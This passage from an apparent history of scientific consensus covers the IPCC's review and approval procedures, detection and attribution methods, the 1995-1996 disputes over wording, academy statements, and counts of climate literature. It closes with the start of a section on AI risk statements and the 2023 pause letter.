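Several of these steps existed in 1990. More than 170 scientists contributed to the first report of Working Group I, which covers the physical science, and about 200 others reviewed it. The lead authors discussed a first draft of the summary in Edinburgh in February 1990. According to the IPCC (1990), the second draft then went through the same wide peer review as the main report, including review by government-designated experts. Delegates settled the final wording at Windsor, England, in May. The IPCC's overview of that year still described the result as the technical assessment of experts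 rather than the position of governments, particularly those that could not take part in every working group.

The IPCC added a separate round of government review in the early 1990s. For the 2001 report, it added review editors and a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. Review editors check that authors have properly considered every substantive comment. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), they must also ensure that the text reflects genuine controversies. Scoping meetings took place before the fourth report, but they became a written step only after the IPCC (2008) procedures, which begin with the review process.

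Governments can influence a report long before the final session. *Governmental Approval* describes oil-producing countries opposing terms such as "fossil fuel" in the outline, although authors still have considerable freedom in how they treat each topic. Some governments also participate far more than others. Eight countries supplied 61 per cent of the 90 government representatives at the IPCC's first session. The IPCC now has 195 members, but only about half regularly send delegates and about a quarter take much part in its work.

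### Three findings on human influence

| Report | Finding on the observed warming | How sure the authors were |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | About the size that models predicted, but also about the size of natural variation | They did not expect unequivocal detection for a decade or more |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | No probability |
| 2001 | Most of the warming over the last 50 years was likely due to greenhouse gases | 66 to 90 per cent |

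The IPCC's 1990 report found that the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century. According to the report, natural variation could have caused most of this warming, or natural cooling could have hidden a still larger greenhouse warming. A sceptic and an alarmed scientist could both accept that statement. Its estimate that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was a decade or more away was close to Schneider's the year before.

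The 2001 finding was both stronger and more confident than the one in 1995. The IPCC's 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* said only that people had some effect on the climate. The 2001 summary named the main cause of the recent warming and attributed more than half of the warming to it. In 2021 the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

### Words for uncertainty

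The first IPCC report, published in 1990, sorted its findings into certainties, results calculated with confidence, and judgements. The first certainty was that a natural greenhouse effect already keeps the Earth warmer than it would otherwise be. The report classed its finding on human influence on the temperature record as a judgement.

This was clearer than most scientific prose, but a reader could not tell how strong a judgement was. Before the third report, Schneider and Richard Moss wrote guidance asking authors to express their confidence on a common scale. Working Group I gave its terms numerical meanings:

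| Term in 2001 | Chance that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | More than 99% |
| Very likely | 90 to 99% |
| Likely | 66 to 90% |
| Medium likelihood | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 10 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 1 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Less than 1% |

The IPCC calls this calibrated language. The numbers are the authors' collective judgement, since nobody can rerun the twentieth century many times and count how often greenhouse gases were the cause. Authors are supposed to base them mainly on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature.

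The terms help meet Miller's condition of shared standards, because two authors who both say "likely" commit themselves to the same range of probabilities. They are less clear to readers. In a 2009 study by the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues, volunteers who read sentences from IPCC reports generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. They interpreted the terms more accurately when the numbers appeared next to the words.

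### The fingerprint method

Scientists detect a change in climate by showing that it exceeds natural variation, and attribute it by working out how much each possible cause contributed. Hansen's 99 per cent confidence had applied only to detection.

Scientists can sometimes distinguish between causes of warming by its pattern, which they cannot do well from a single global average. Greenhouse gases warm the surface but cool the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Sulphate particles from burning coal mostly cool industrial regions and the areas downwind of them. A fingerprint study compares these predicted patterns with the observed one.

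The German physicist Klaus Hasselmann published the statistical basis for this in 1979, the year of the Charney report. The basic equation in its later form is:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + u

Here y is the list of observed temperature changes at many places, and perhaps in several periods. Each x is the pattern that a climate model predicts for one cause, such as greenhouse gases or sulphate particles, and u is natural variation. The analyst estimates the values of β, the factors that scale the predicted patterns to best match the observations. A β of 1 means the model has the size of the effect right, while a β of 0 means the pattern is absent from the observations.

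Places with erratic weather should count for less. In the simplest case, with one cause and places that vary independently, the best estimate is:

β = Σ(xy/σ²) / Σ(x²/σ²)

where σ is the typical size of natural variation at each place, and the standard error of β is 1/√Σ(x²/σ²). Suppose that a model predicts 0.6°C of warming over land and 0.3°C over the ocean, and that thermometers show 0.5°C and 0.4°C. If natural variation is 0.2°C over land and 0.1°C over the ocean, β is 19.5/18, or 1.08, with a standard error of 0.24. The 95 per cent range is about 0.6 to 1.5. It excludes zero, so the analyst has detected the pattern, and it includes one, so the observed change is consistent with the predicted size. A real study has many more places, and they do not vary independently. It replaces σ² with C, a matrix recording how natural variation in each place is related to variation in every other,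 and the estimate becomes β = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y, where the columns of X are the predicted patterns.

For attribution, the analyst must also show that other plausible causes, such as the sun and volcanoes, do not explain the change equally well. The method does not assume that the model has the right climate sensitivity. A model that responds twice as strongly as the real climate can still predict the right pattern, in which case β will be about one half.

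The most serious weakness is in the estimate of natural variation. Thermometer records are too short to show how much the climate varies by itself over a century, and people were already affecting it during most of that time. Researchers therefore run a climate model for hundreds of simulated years without changing the greenhouse gases or the sun, and measure how much its climate varies. If it varies too little, a natural change will look like one caused by people. In 1999 Myles Allen and Simon Tett added a check that compares the observed changes left unexplained by the best match with the variation the model produces. The check can reveal that a model varies too little, but it is less useful for slow changes because a short record contains few examples of them.

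### What changed between 1990 and 2001

In 1989 Schneider had objected that most models implied about twice as much warming over the previous century as thermometers showed. Sulphate pollution, which reflects sunlight and offsets some of the greenhouse warming, explained part of the difference. In 1995 John Mitchell and his colleagues at the British Meteorological Office's Hadley Centre published a simulation that included both greenhouse gases and sulphates. Adding sulphates slowed the modelled warming and brought both its average and its geographical pattern closer to the record. For the coming decades, their model projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade with greenhouse gases alone and 0.2°C with sulphates included.

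Critics could reasonably object to a match with the global average temperature, because the strength of sulphate cooling was so uncertain that a modeller could choose a value to fit almost any record. The objection is weaker against a match with the regional pattern, because sulphates cool particular regions and a modeller can't move them to improve the fit.

Pattern studies were the main new evidence in 1995. Most still used a simpler method than the equation above, calculating the correlation between the predicted and observed patterns and checking whether it grew over time. Benjamin Santer, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led several of these studies. He and his colleagues found that the match between observed temperatures and a model with both greenhouse gases and sulphates was improving, and that natural variation in the models rarely produced so large an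 improvement.

Gabriele Hegerl, Hasselmann and others applied the optimal method to surface temperatures. They estimated a chance of less than 2.5 to 5 per cent that natural variation alone had caused the warming trend of the previous 20 to 30 years, depending on which estimate of natural variation they used. They wrote that they could not yet attribute the warming uniquely to greenhouse gases, because they did not know enough about the patterns that other causes would produce.

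One of Santer's studies, published in *Nature* in 1996, used weather balloon measurements from 1963 to 1987 to compare temperatures at different heights. Patrick Michaels, who had questioned the surface record in 1989, and Paul Knappenberger pointed out that balloon data were available for 1958 to 1995. In the longer record, a striking area of warming in the southern mid-troposphere largely disappeared. Santer's group replied that the longer record still showed the broader pattern of a warmer lower atmosphere beneath a cooler stratosphere. The criticism weakened one piece of evidence for human influence, but the overall case did not depend on it.

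The longer surface temperature record also helped, because each added decade made a temporary natural fluctuation a less plausible explanation for the warming. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, its particles cooled the world for about two years, roughly as Hansen's group had predicted. Temperatures then rose again, and 1998 became the warmest year yet recorded.

For the third report, researchers could separate natural and human causes with the same model. Peter Stott and his Hadley Centre colleagues (2000) ran theirs with changes in the sun and volcanoes alone, with human influences alone, and with both. Natural causes helped to explain the warming of the early twentieth century but not that of its last decades. The report estimated that the sun and volcanoes together had had a cooling influence for the previous two decades, and possibly four, even as the planet warmed.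 This is probably the strongest reason for the new claim about "most" of the warming.

The Third Assessment Report (2001) also used tree rings and other indirect records to argue that the Northern Hemisphere had warmed more in the twentieth century than in any other of the past thousand years. The reconstruction by Michael Mann and his colleagues became the report's best-known graph and was criticized for years. A US National Research Council panel supported its main conclusion in 2006, with less confidence about the period before 1600. But unusual warmth does not identify a cause, and the conclusions of the fingerprint studies do not depend on the graph.

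### The Madrid meeting, November 1995

Working Group I met in Madrid for three days to approve the summary of the second report. John Houghton, a Welsh meteorologist, chaired the discussions. According to Weart's *Madrid 1995*, about 400 scientists had drafted the underlying reports and another 500 had reviewed them, but few people would ever read the reports in full. Many lobbyists for fossil fuel companies attended, and the delegations of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait openly sided with them, challenging both the science and how the authors described it.

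Delegates argued over a few words in the statement on human influence. They considered the "weight" and the "preponderance" of evidence before accepting "balance", which the Saudis preferred. They also debated whether the evidence "demonstrated" or "indicated" a human influence, and settled on "suggests". The first draft had called the influence "appreciable", and others proposed "significant" and "identifiable". The session ran past its scheduled end, the interpreters went home, and the building was due to close at 12:30 a.m.

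Bolin had said little in public but had talked privately with every faction. The British delegate mentioned the word "discernible" to him, and he proposed the phrase "discernible human influence". The delegates applauded, and the Saudis did not object.

Some of the concessions were smaller than they sound. In an American civil court, a preponderance of evidence means only that something is more likely than not, which is roughly what "balance" suggests to a British reader. Replacing "appreciable" with "discernible" mattered more, because an influence can be discernible without being large, and the evidence in 1995 better supported that weaker claim.

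Tired people reached the agreement at midnight, which fits Miller's worry about consensus that forms for reasons unrelated to the truth, but the pressure in Madrid was mainly towards a weaker sentence. Governments that stood to lose from the finding had ample opportunity to attack it and obtained only softer wording. This gives some assurance that the final wording did not overstate the evidence, though it may have understated it.

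### The dispute over chapter 8

The sentence was based on the report's eighth chapter, which dealt with detection and attribution. Santer, the chapter's convening lead author, revised it after the meeting in Madrid, and it appeared in print in June 1996.

On 12 June Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC of a "major deception" in the *Wall Street Journal*. Seitz was a physicist, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences and chairman of the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that opposed limits on greenhouse gases. He wrote that somebody had changed or deleted more than 15 sections of the chapter after its scientists had accepted a supposedly final text. The cuts included a statement that no study had positively attributed all or part of the observed climate change to human causes. He said he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process" in more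 than sixty years in American science. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, had already circulated similar charges.

Santer and forty other scientists replied in the same newspaper on 25 June. They explained that Santer had made the changes himself, in response to comments that governments, scientists and other organisations had sent before the meeting or raised during it. Under IPCC procedure, authors were expected to respond to such comments, so leaving the chapter unchanged would have been a breach. They argued that the chapter was as cautious after Madrid as before. They added that Seitz had taken no part in the work and had not asked any of them what had happened. Bolin and Houghton also wrote to say that nobody had broken the rules.

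Some of the deleted material came from a concluding summary, which Santer removed because no other chapter had one. The published chapter still included a long discussion of uncertainty, with an acknowledgment that few scientists would claim a completely unambiguous attribution. That statement is close to one that Seitz complained had been deleted. The last part of the policymakers' summary was headed "There are still many uncertainties". These passages are hard to reconcile with a plan to hide doubt.

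Seitz had a better argument about procedure. Two weeks before Madrid, the US State Department had asked Houghton to keep the chapters open until after the meeting and to have the authors revise them in light of the discussion there. The critics saw this as political interference. Paul Edwards, a historian of climate science, and Schneider later examined the episode and found no breach of the rules, but they found the rules unclear about how authors should revise a chapter after the governments had met. Their judgement was not entirely independent, because Schneider took part in the IPCC and was a friend of several people involved, but it is consistent with the documents that both sides cited.

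It was bound to look suspicious that an author had altered the underlying chapter after delegates negotiated the summary. Under current IPCC procedures, apart from minor editing, authors may change an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list the changes in writing. The IPCC also publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses once a report is final. Readers in 1996 had no such record and had to decide whether to believe Seitz or Santer.

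### The InterAcademy Council review of 2010

The IPCC's procedures failed more plainly in 2007. The fourth report's volume on the impacts of climate change gave a high probability that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. The date came from a campaign group's publication and had no sound scientific basis. Reviewers had queried the passage, but the date stayed in. The mistake became widely known in January 2010, shortly after emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia were published.

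The United Nations secretary-general and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, a body formed by the world's science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Hicks and Ward (2013) date the council's report to 31 August 2010. The reviewers, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, judged the assessment process successful overall. They did not reassess the science, so their report is not evidence about whether the IPCC's findings are right.

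They recommended that the IPCC:

- create an executive committee to act between the yearly meetings of governments
- limit its chair to a single assessment
- adopt a policy on conflicts of interest
- give review editors more authority to make authors answer comments
- indicate clearly where a chapter relies on sources without peer review
- give numerical probabilities only when there is enough evidence for them.

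Lastly, the reviewers criticized how authors had used calibrated language. They found that the summary on impacts assigned high confidence to statements so vague that they were hard to disprove, and that the numbers made these weak claims look precise.

The IPCC (2011) completed much of its response in Kampala, Uganda, in November 2011, when it made decisions on the review process, its guidance to authors and the sessions at which governments approve summaries. It also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. Checks are unlikely to catch every error in reports this large. Working Group I alone had 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 other contributors for its 2013 report.

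### Is the process too cautious, or closed to dissent?

Hansen and others have argued that a body that needs so many people to agree will tend to understate danger. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues described a habit of "erring on the side of least drama". They attributed it to scientists' norms of restraint and fear of being accused of exaggeration.

Sea level is their best example. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues calculated in 2012 that it was rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, about 60 per cent faster than the IPCC's central projection. The IPCC's 2007 report had left a possible acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets out of its main range because its authors could not agree how to estimate it. The report stated the omission, but many readers noticed only the range. Michael Oppenheimer and others warned in 2007 that the search for agreement could hide the risks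 experts disagree about most.

The 1990 report's temperature projection, by contrast, was certainly not too low. The report projected 0.3°C of warming per decade without new controls on emissions, and the world then warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade. Slower growth in some greenhouse gases explains part of the difference. Caution seems to have affected the IPCC's treatment of poorly understood processes more than its work as a whole.

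Other critics complain that the IPCC suppresses dissent. Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at MIT who doubted that warming would be large, was a lead author of the 2001 report, which suggests that the IPCC did not simply exclude dissenters. He praised the full report but objected that the summary left out its qualifications. That objection is harder to dismiss, because a short text that governments negotiate will always omit some doubts.

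The stolen emails contain the strongest evidence of an attempt to shut out opponents. In 2004 Phil Jones, who would help lead a chapter of the next report, wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of it "somehow". This intention was improper. At least one of the papers, by Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels, was missing from early drafts of the chapter. Reviewers objected during open review, and as a result the published chapter cites the paper, although McKitrick considers the treatment unfair.

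The IPCC has no minority reports. Its principles let governments that disagree with a text have their views recorded on request, and require chapters to represent scientific disagreements where appropriate. But chapter authors decide whether a dissenting view has enough support to be included. Review editors and published comments let outsiders check that decision afterwards, which was impossible with the academy's radiation report of 1956.

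### The IPCC in late 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump directed US agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC among the non-UN organisations, although two UN agencies founded it.

There is no formal way to leave the IPCC. Any member of the United Nations or the WMO can take part, and a government that wants to withdraw stops participating. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* (2026), the United States had begun to do so a year earlier. In February 2025 it missed a plenary session for the first time since 1988. It nominated no authors for the seventh assessment, now under way, and paid nothing in 2025. NASA ended the contract for the office supporting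 the working group on reducing emissions.

US funding matters to the IPCC because it has made up about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, or some $67 million. American scientists are still taking part, although their government has left. Universities and other organisations nominate them, and 55 of the seventh assessment's authors, about one in twelve, work at US institutions. But unless the US government returns, it will have no say in the wording of the summaries, a power American officials wanted when they pressed for an intergovernmental panel in the 1980s.

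The remaining members have been unable to agree on when to publish. The scientists who lead the working groups proposed finishing all three main reports by September 2028, in time for that November's United Nations review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several other countries want the second and third reports in 2029. In October 2026 a session in Addis Ababa ended without a timetable or a budget. Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026) counts this as the sixth failure since 2024. UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock* reports that nearly 120 of the 664 authors then said in an open letter that they would keep working.

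Countries that want more time for the reports argue that scientists in poorer countries need it to publish research and take part properly. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body (2026)* quotes Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, as saying that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Russia's economy ministry said that tying reports to negotiations threatened the IPCC's independence. Their opponents suspect oil producers of stalling. The concern about participation is legitimate, since authors from developing countries have had less influence over past reports. But the least developed countries, which might be expected to gain from a slower schedule, called the delay a betrayal and want the reports before the 2028 review.

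In early December the governments met again online and agreed a 2027 budget of about 10 million Swiss francs. According to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*, a French diplomat said that the countries favouring later publication had first proposed only partial funding, but gave way after China joined the majority. The governments postponed the decision on the timetable to a session in Singapore in March 2027, as Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026) reports.

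## Academy statements and counts of the climate literature, 2001 onwards

In May 2001, a few months after the IPCC attributed most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases, sixteen national academies of science issued a joint statement supporting that finding. The US National Academy of Sciences had assessed the question alone in 1979, but academies did not issue a joint statement on the cause of warming until there was an international finding to endorse. From 2004, researchers also counted papers to try to measure how widely scientists agreed.

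### The joint statement of May 2001

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy, proposed the statement, and *Science* printed it on 18 May. The Royal Society's *The Science of Climate Change* (2001) lists sixteen signatories, the academies of Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Canada, the Caribbean, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Italy, Malaysia, New Zealand and Sweden. Other accounts add Turkey, for a total of seventeen.

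An Australian National University submission to Australia's parliament (2001) described the academy statement as a response to President George W. Bush's claim that the science was incomplete. Bush had given this as one reason the United States would not implement the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that committed developed countries to cut their emissions.

The academies wrote that the IPCC's work "represents the consensus of the international scientific community", and they endorsed its method of reaching that consensus. They offered no new evidence about the climate. Their main figures, a warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100 and at least 90 per cent certainty that temperatures would keep rising, came from the IPCC. Only the policy advice was their own, and in it they called ratifying Kyoto "a small but essential first step". The statement is still good evidence of the IPCC's standing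 among scientists in rich and poor countries.

Richard Lindzen, the MIT sceptic who had been a lead author for the IPCC, told the BBC that endorsing the IPCC's process "borders on the cynical". He complained that the IPCC claimed the support of thousands of scientists but had asked almost none of them, and that it worked to lower standards than the US academy. He was right that most contributors work on one chapter and never vote on the main finding. The White House had just asked the US academy to check the IPCC's work, which would test his comparison of the two.

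This request was also why the US academy had not signed. In the same BBC article, preserved by the blogger borislvin, Robert May, the Royal Society's president, said that every other academy he approached had agreed. The Americans felt they could not pre-empt their own review. May's predecessor, Aaron Klug, recalls in Web of Stories' *G8 Summit* that he asked Bruce Alberts, the US academy's president, for a joint statement around the start of 2000. Alberts was sympathetic but declined, because Al Gore was running for president and the academy would have seemed to be taking his side. When an academy doesn't sign a statement, that is therefore poor evidence that its members disagree with it.

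### The National Research Council's check on the IPCC

The White House wrote to Alberts on 11 May 2001, asking where climate science was most and least certain and whether the IPCC's summaries differed in substance from its full reports. The National Research Council, the academy's operating arm, appointed eleven scientists, seven of them academy members, according to the National Academies' *Leading Climate Scientists Advise White House on Global Warming* (2001). They included Lindzen and James Hansen. The academy paid for the study itself. The committee met for two days in Irvine, California, and published its report on 6 June.

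The National Research Council's *Climate Change Science* (2001) stated that greenhouse gases were accumulating because of human activities and causing temperatures to rise. The committee judged that the changes of the last several decades were "likely mostly due to human activities", but it could not rule out that natural variability explained a significant part of them. It also concluded that the IPCC's finding on the last 50 years accurately reflected scientific thinking.

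The committee's reservation about natural variability is compatible with the IPCC's finding. The IPCC had called that finding only "likely", which left at least a 10 per cent chance that greenhouse gases had not caused most of the warming, and the committee stated that doubt explicitly. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a critic of the report, asked how the committee could open with such a categorical sentence and qualify it two sentences later. But the opening sentence is about whether human emissions cause warming, while the later one is about how much of the observed warming they caused, which is much harder to be sure of.

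The National Research Council partly agreed with Lindzen's complaint that the IPCC's summaries left out qualifications. Its committee found that the summary for policymakers put less emphasis than the full report on the reasons for uncertainty, and more on the causes for concern. It attributed the difference to scientists and officials settling the text together. But American lead authors told the committee that nobody had made changes without the consent of the scientists in charge of the chapters, and that most of the changes had mattered little.

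The committee could not repeat the work of hundreds of authors in a two-day meeting, so it reviewed the IPCC's judgement rather than forming a wholly independent one. Its agreement still carries more weight than the joint statement, because the administration that requested the review was looking for uncertainties, the committee included an established critic, and it went through the science question by question. In 2010, after a longer study for Congress, the National Academies stated without the earlier reservation that human activities were largely responsible for climate change.

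### The 2005 statement and the quarrel over it

The US academy joined the next major statement. On 7 June 2005, a month before the G8 summit at Gleneagles in Scotland, the academies of the G8 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed it with those of Brazil, China and India. The statement began with the heading "Climate change is real". The academies again cited the IPCC's 2001 report for the claim that human activities had probably caused most of the recent warming. *World scientists statement on global warming* (Hawkins, 2005) includes a copy of the statement.

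The academies' advice was more general than in 2001 and did not include a call to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. In the Royal Society's *Global response to climate change* (2005), they asked leaders to acknowledge that the threat of climate change was clear and increasing, to launch a study of possible targets for greenhouse gas concentrations, and to identify cost-effective steps that would contribute to large, long-term cuts in emissions.

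The Royal Society announced the statement in a press release, *Clear science demands prompt action on climate change say G8 science academies* (2005), in which May called US climate policy "misguided". He said the Bush administration had consistently refused the US academy's advice. As evidence, he quoted the academy's 1992 conclusion that greenhouse warming was "a potential threat sufficient to justify action now", and added that this meant reducing emissions.

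In a letter to Senator Larry Craig (National Academy of Sciences, 2005), Alberts wrote that his academy had not seen the press release in advance and did not share its views. He said the release misrepresented both the joint statement and the 1992 report, and that he had written to May to complain. But he stood by the joint statement, which he considered consistent with rigorously reviewed reports.

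Alberts had the better case about the attack on Bush, because ten of the eleven academies had no part in writing it. His complaint about the 1992 report is weaker. In 1998 his own academy's council had quoted that report as finding that the threat merited "prompt responses" and as recommending investment in measures to limit warming, as insurance. May's paraphrase was blunter than the original but close to its meaning. The disagreement did no lasting harm to relations between the two academies, which published a joint guide to the evidence for human-caused climate change in 2014.

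The dispute in Russia damaged the statement more. Yuri Osipov had signed it as president of the Russian Academy of Sciences. On 1 July Yuri Izrael, who chaired the academy's seminar on climate change and the Kyoto Protocol, called the signature a "misunderstanding". He said that the first collective discussion of the text was held only that day, more than three weeks after its publication, and that the seminar had asked Osipov to withdraw. According to Sobisevich's *The Activities of the Russian Academy of Science's Council* (2020), Osipov himself had reported to President Putin in May 2004 that the scientists in these discussions thought Kyoto had no scientific basis.

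The Reason Foundation's *National Academies' Statement on Global Warming Unravels* presents the American and Russian protests together as the collapse of the joint statement. This is wrong about Alberts, who did not withdraw his signature. It is partly right about Russia, although much of the seminar's objection was to Kyoto, which the statement had not asked countries to ratify. The Russian academy signed another joint statement on climate in 2007.

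### What an academy's name adds

A dispute in 1998 shows how an academy statement differs from a list of signatures. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who had attacked the IPCC two years earlier, promoted a petition asking scientists to urge the Senate to reject Kyoto. The petition came with a manuscript laid out like an article in the academy's journal. The academy's council replied in its *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998) that the academy had nothing to do with the petition, that no peer-reviewed journal had published the manuscript, and that the petition did not reflect the academy's expert reports. The council listed its seventeen members by name and noted that one had abstained and another had been unable to take part.

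Seitz could speak for himself and collect the names of people who agreed with him, but the council spoke for the academy and had to answer for its earlier committees' conclusions. An academy also has more to lose than most signatories, because a serious mistake on one subject weakens its advice on others. Academies are therefore slow to issue statements. They had hoped to publish one in May 2005, but Alberts told Craig that drafting it and getting every academy's approval took longer than expected.

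An academy can approve a statement without a vote of its members. According to the campaign website Powerbase, the Royal Society's journal used to carry a notice that the society never gave its opinion "as a Body" on any subject, but the society had quietly dropped the notice by the 1960s. In 2010, 43 fellows complained in a letter that some of the society's climate statements, including comments by May, were oversimplified. *Royal Society to Update Its Guide to Climate Change Science* (2010) reports that neither the letter nor the names had become public. The 43 were a small minority of more than a thousand fellows, and a statement can be oversimplified without being false, but the society agreed to revise its guide.

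Academies elect members from every science, and few of those members study the climate. The joint statements signed by sixteen and eleven academies both relied on the IPCC for their central findings, so the signatures should not be counted as independent assessments. If the IPCC had made a mistake, the academies would probably have repeated it. How an academy examined the evidence before signing therefore matters more than how many others signed. The same is true of academies' later statements on AI.

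### Oreskes's count of 928 abstracts

By 2004 the IPCC, the National Research Council and several American scientific societies had published compatible conclusions. The historian Naomi Oreskes thought it unlikely that such bodies would stray far from their members' opinions, because they draft their statements through many rounds of comment, but she thought they might play down dissent. To test this, she examined 928 abstracts published in journals between 1993 and 2003. Her article in *Science* gave the search phrase as "climate change", but a 2005 correction in the journal changed this to "global climate change", which finds far fewer papers.

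None of the 928 papers rejected the view that the climate was changing and that human activities were at least part of the reason. Oreskes counted 75 per cent as accepting it. She broke this figure down in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Oreskes, 2007): about 20 per cent of the papers endorsed the view explicitly, roughly half dealt with the effects of climate change, and 5 per cent proposed ways to limit it. She classed the remaining quarter, which dealt with research methods or ancient climates, as neutral.

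The main objection is to the 75 per cent figure. As Oreskes acknowledged, someone can study how a forest responds to warming without having an opinion on what causes the warming. *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), by Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman, notes that critics accused her of overstating the agreement on similar grounds. The finding of no rejections does not depend on how she classed those papers. If one relevant paper in 310 had rejected the consensus, a random sample of 928 would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them. But the sample represents only papers that used her search phrase, and Oreskes expected some of the thousands of others to be sceptical.

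### How Cook and colleagues reached 97 per cent

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, searched for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and kept 11,944, a much larger set. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, rated the abstracts without seeing the authors' names, the journal or the date. Two people rated each abstract on a seven-point scale, from explicit endorsement of the view that humans are causing more than half of the warming to explicit rejection. The two raters disagreed about the level of endorsement in 33 per cent of cases at first and in 16 per cent after comparing their reasons. A third person settled the remaining disagreements.

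| Position in the abstract | Abstracts | Share of all abstracts | Share of those taking a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses human-caused warming | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejects it | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain about the cause (estimated from a sample) | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% | Left out |

The 97 per cent figure is the 3,896 endorsements divided by 4,014, the number of abstracts left after excluding those without a position. Dividing by all 11,944 abstracts gives about 33 per cent. The ratio of endorsements to rejections is about 50 to 1 in either case.

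Cook and colleagues reply that many abstracts should be expected to take no position when scientists agree, because scientists write about open questions and don't restate what their readers already accept. To test this, they asked authors to rate their own papers in full. They received usable ratings from 1,189 authors, who found no position in only 35.5 per cent of 2,142 papers. Where the abstract had taken no position, authors rated 53.8 per cent of the papers as endorsing human-caused warming. Across all the papers, they rated about 63 per cent as endorsing it and fewer than 2 per cent as rejecting it or uncertain, so 97.2 per cent of the papers with a position endorsed it.

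This is a good reply to the objection that leaving out abstracts with no stated position created the agreement. It isn't conclusive, because only 14 per cent of the invited authors responded, and they may have had stronger views than the rest.

Critics have a better argument about what the 97 per cent agreed on. Cook and colleagues introduce the consensus as the view that human activity is very likely causing *most* of the current warming, but they also counted abstracts that only stated or implied that people contribute to it. Ikon London Magazine reprinted a comment that puts the consensus at 0.3 per cent by counting only abstracts that explicitly attribute more than half of the warming to people. It is absurd to treat every author who gave no quantity as a non-supporter, as that figure does. But Cook's count supports the claim that people are warming the planet more directly than it supports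 the IPCC's finding that they are causing most of the warming.

In his *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016), the economist Richard Tol also objected that Cook's team had not tested for systematic differences between raters or explained how it kept them independent, and that many abstracts were unaccounted for. He nevertheless thought the study could become the best available estimate if these questions were answered. The raters accepted the consensus, which might have biased them towards finding it, but scientists who rated their own papers reported more endorsement than the raters had.

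The choice of papers and raters affects the details. When Cook's team re-examined Oreskes's period using her search phrase, they also found no rejections among 894 papers. However, they rated only 28 per cent as endorsements, compared with her 75 per cent, because they rarely treated a paper on impacts as an implicit endorsement. At the rejection rate in their full set, they would have expected about six rejections among the 894 papers, so her phrase or choice of years apparently picked up fewer sceptical papers than the wider search. Klaus-Martin Schulte reported six explicit rejections among papers from 2004 to early 2007, while Cook's team found none in a similar set.

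The study also had a public purpose. Cook told Scientific American, in *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, that people who think scientists agree are more likely to think that society should act. In a 2012 poll, 57 per cent of Americans denied or did not know that scientists agreed on human-caused warming.

### The count of papers since 2012

Mark Lynas and two colleagues updated the count in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021). They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and found four that were explicitly or implicitly sceptical. They also searched the full set for keywords common in sceptical papers and found 28 sceptical papers.

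The rise from 97 to more than 99 per cent partly reflects a change of method. Cook's team left out papers that took no position, while Lynas and colleagues expressed the consensus as a share of all papers, so papers that never mentioned the cause of warming counted towards it. Their result is better read as a measure of how rare published dissent had become. Four sceptical papers in 3,000 is 0.13 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.04 to 0.34 per cent. At that rate, the full set of 88,125 papers would include about 120 sceptical ones, so the keyword search probably missed most of them.

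## Signed statements on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

The academies that signed joint statements on climate in 2001 and 2005 could cite an IPCC report. When AI researchers and executives began to sign statements about catastrophic risk in 2023, no comparable assessment existed. Over the next three years they signed four widely reported statements with quite different demands. Some signatories also wrote papers explaining their reasons.

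### The pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the time to agree on safety rules, which outsiders would audit. According to Fortune (2023), the institute, whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was already among the most vocal groups calling for more regulation of AI.

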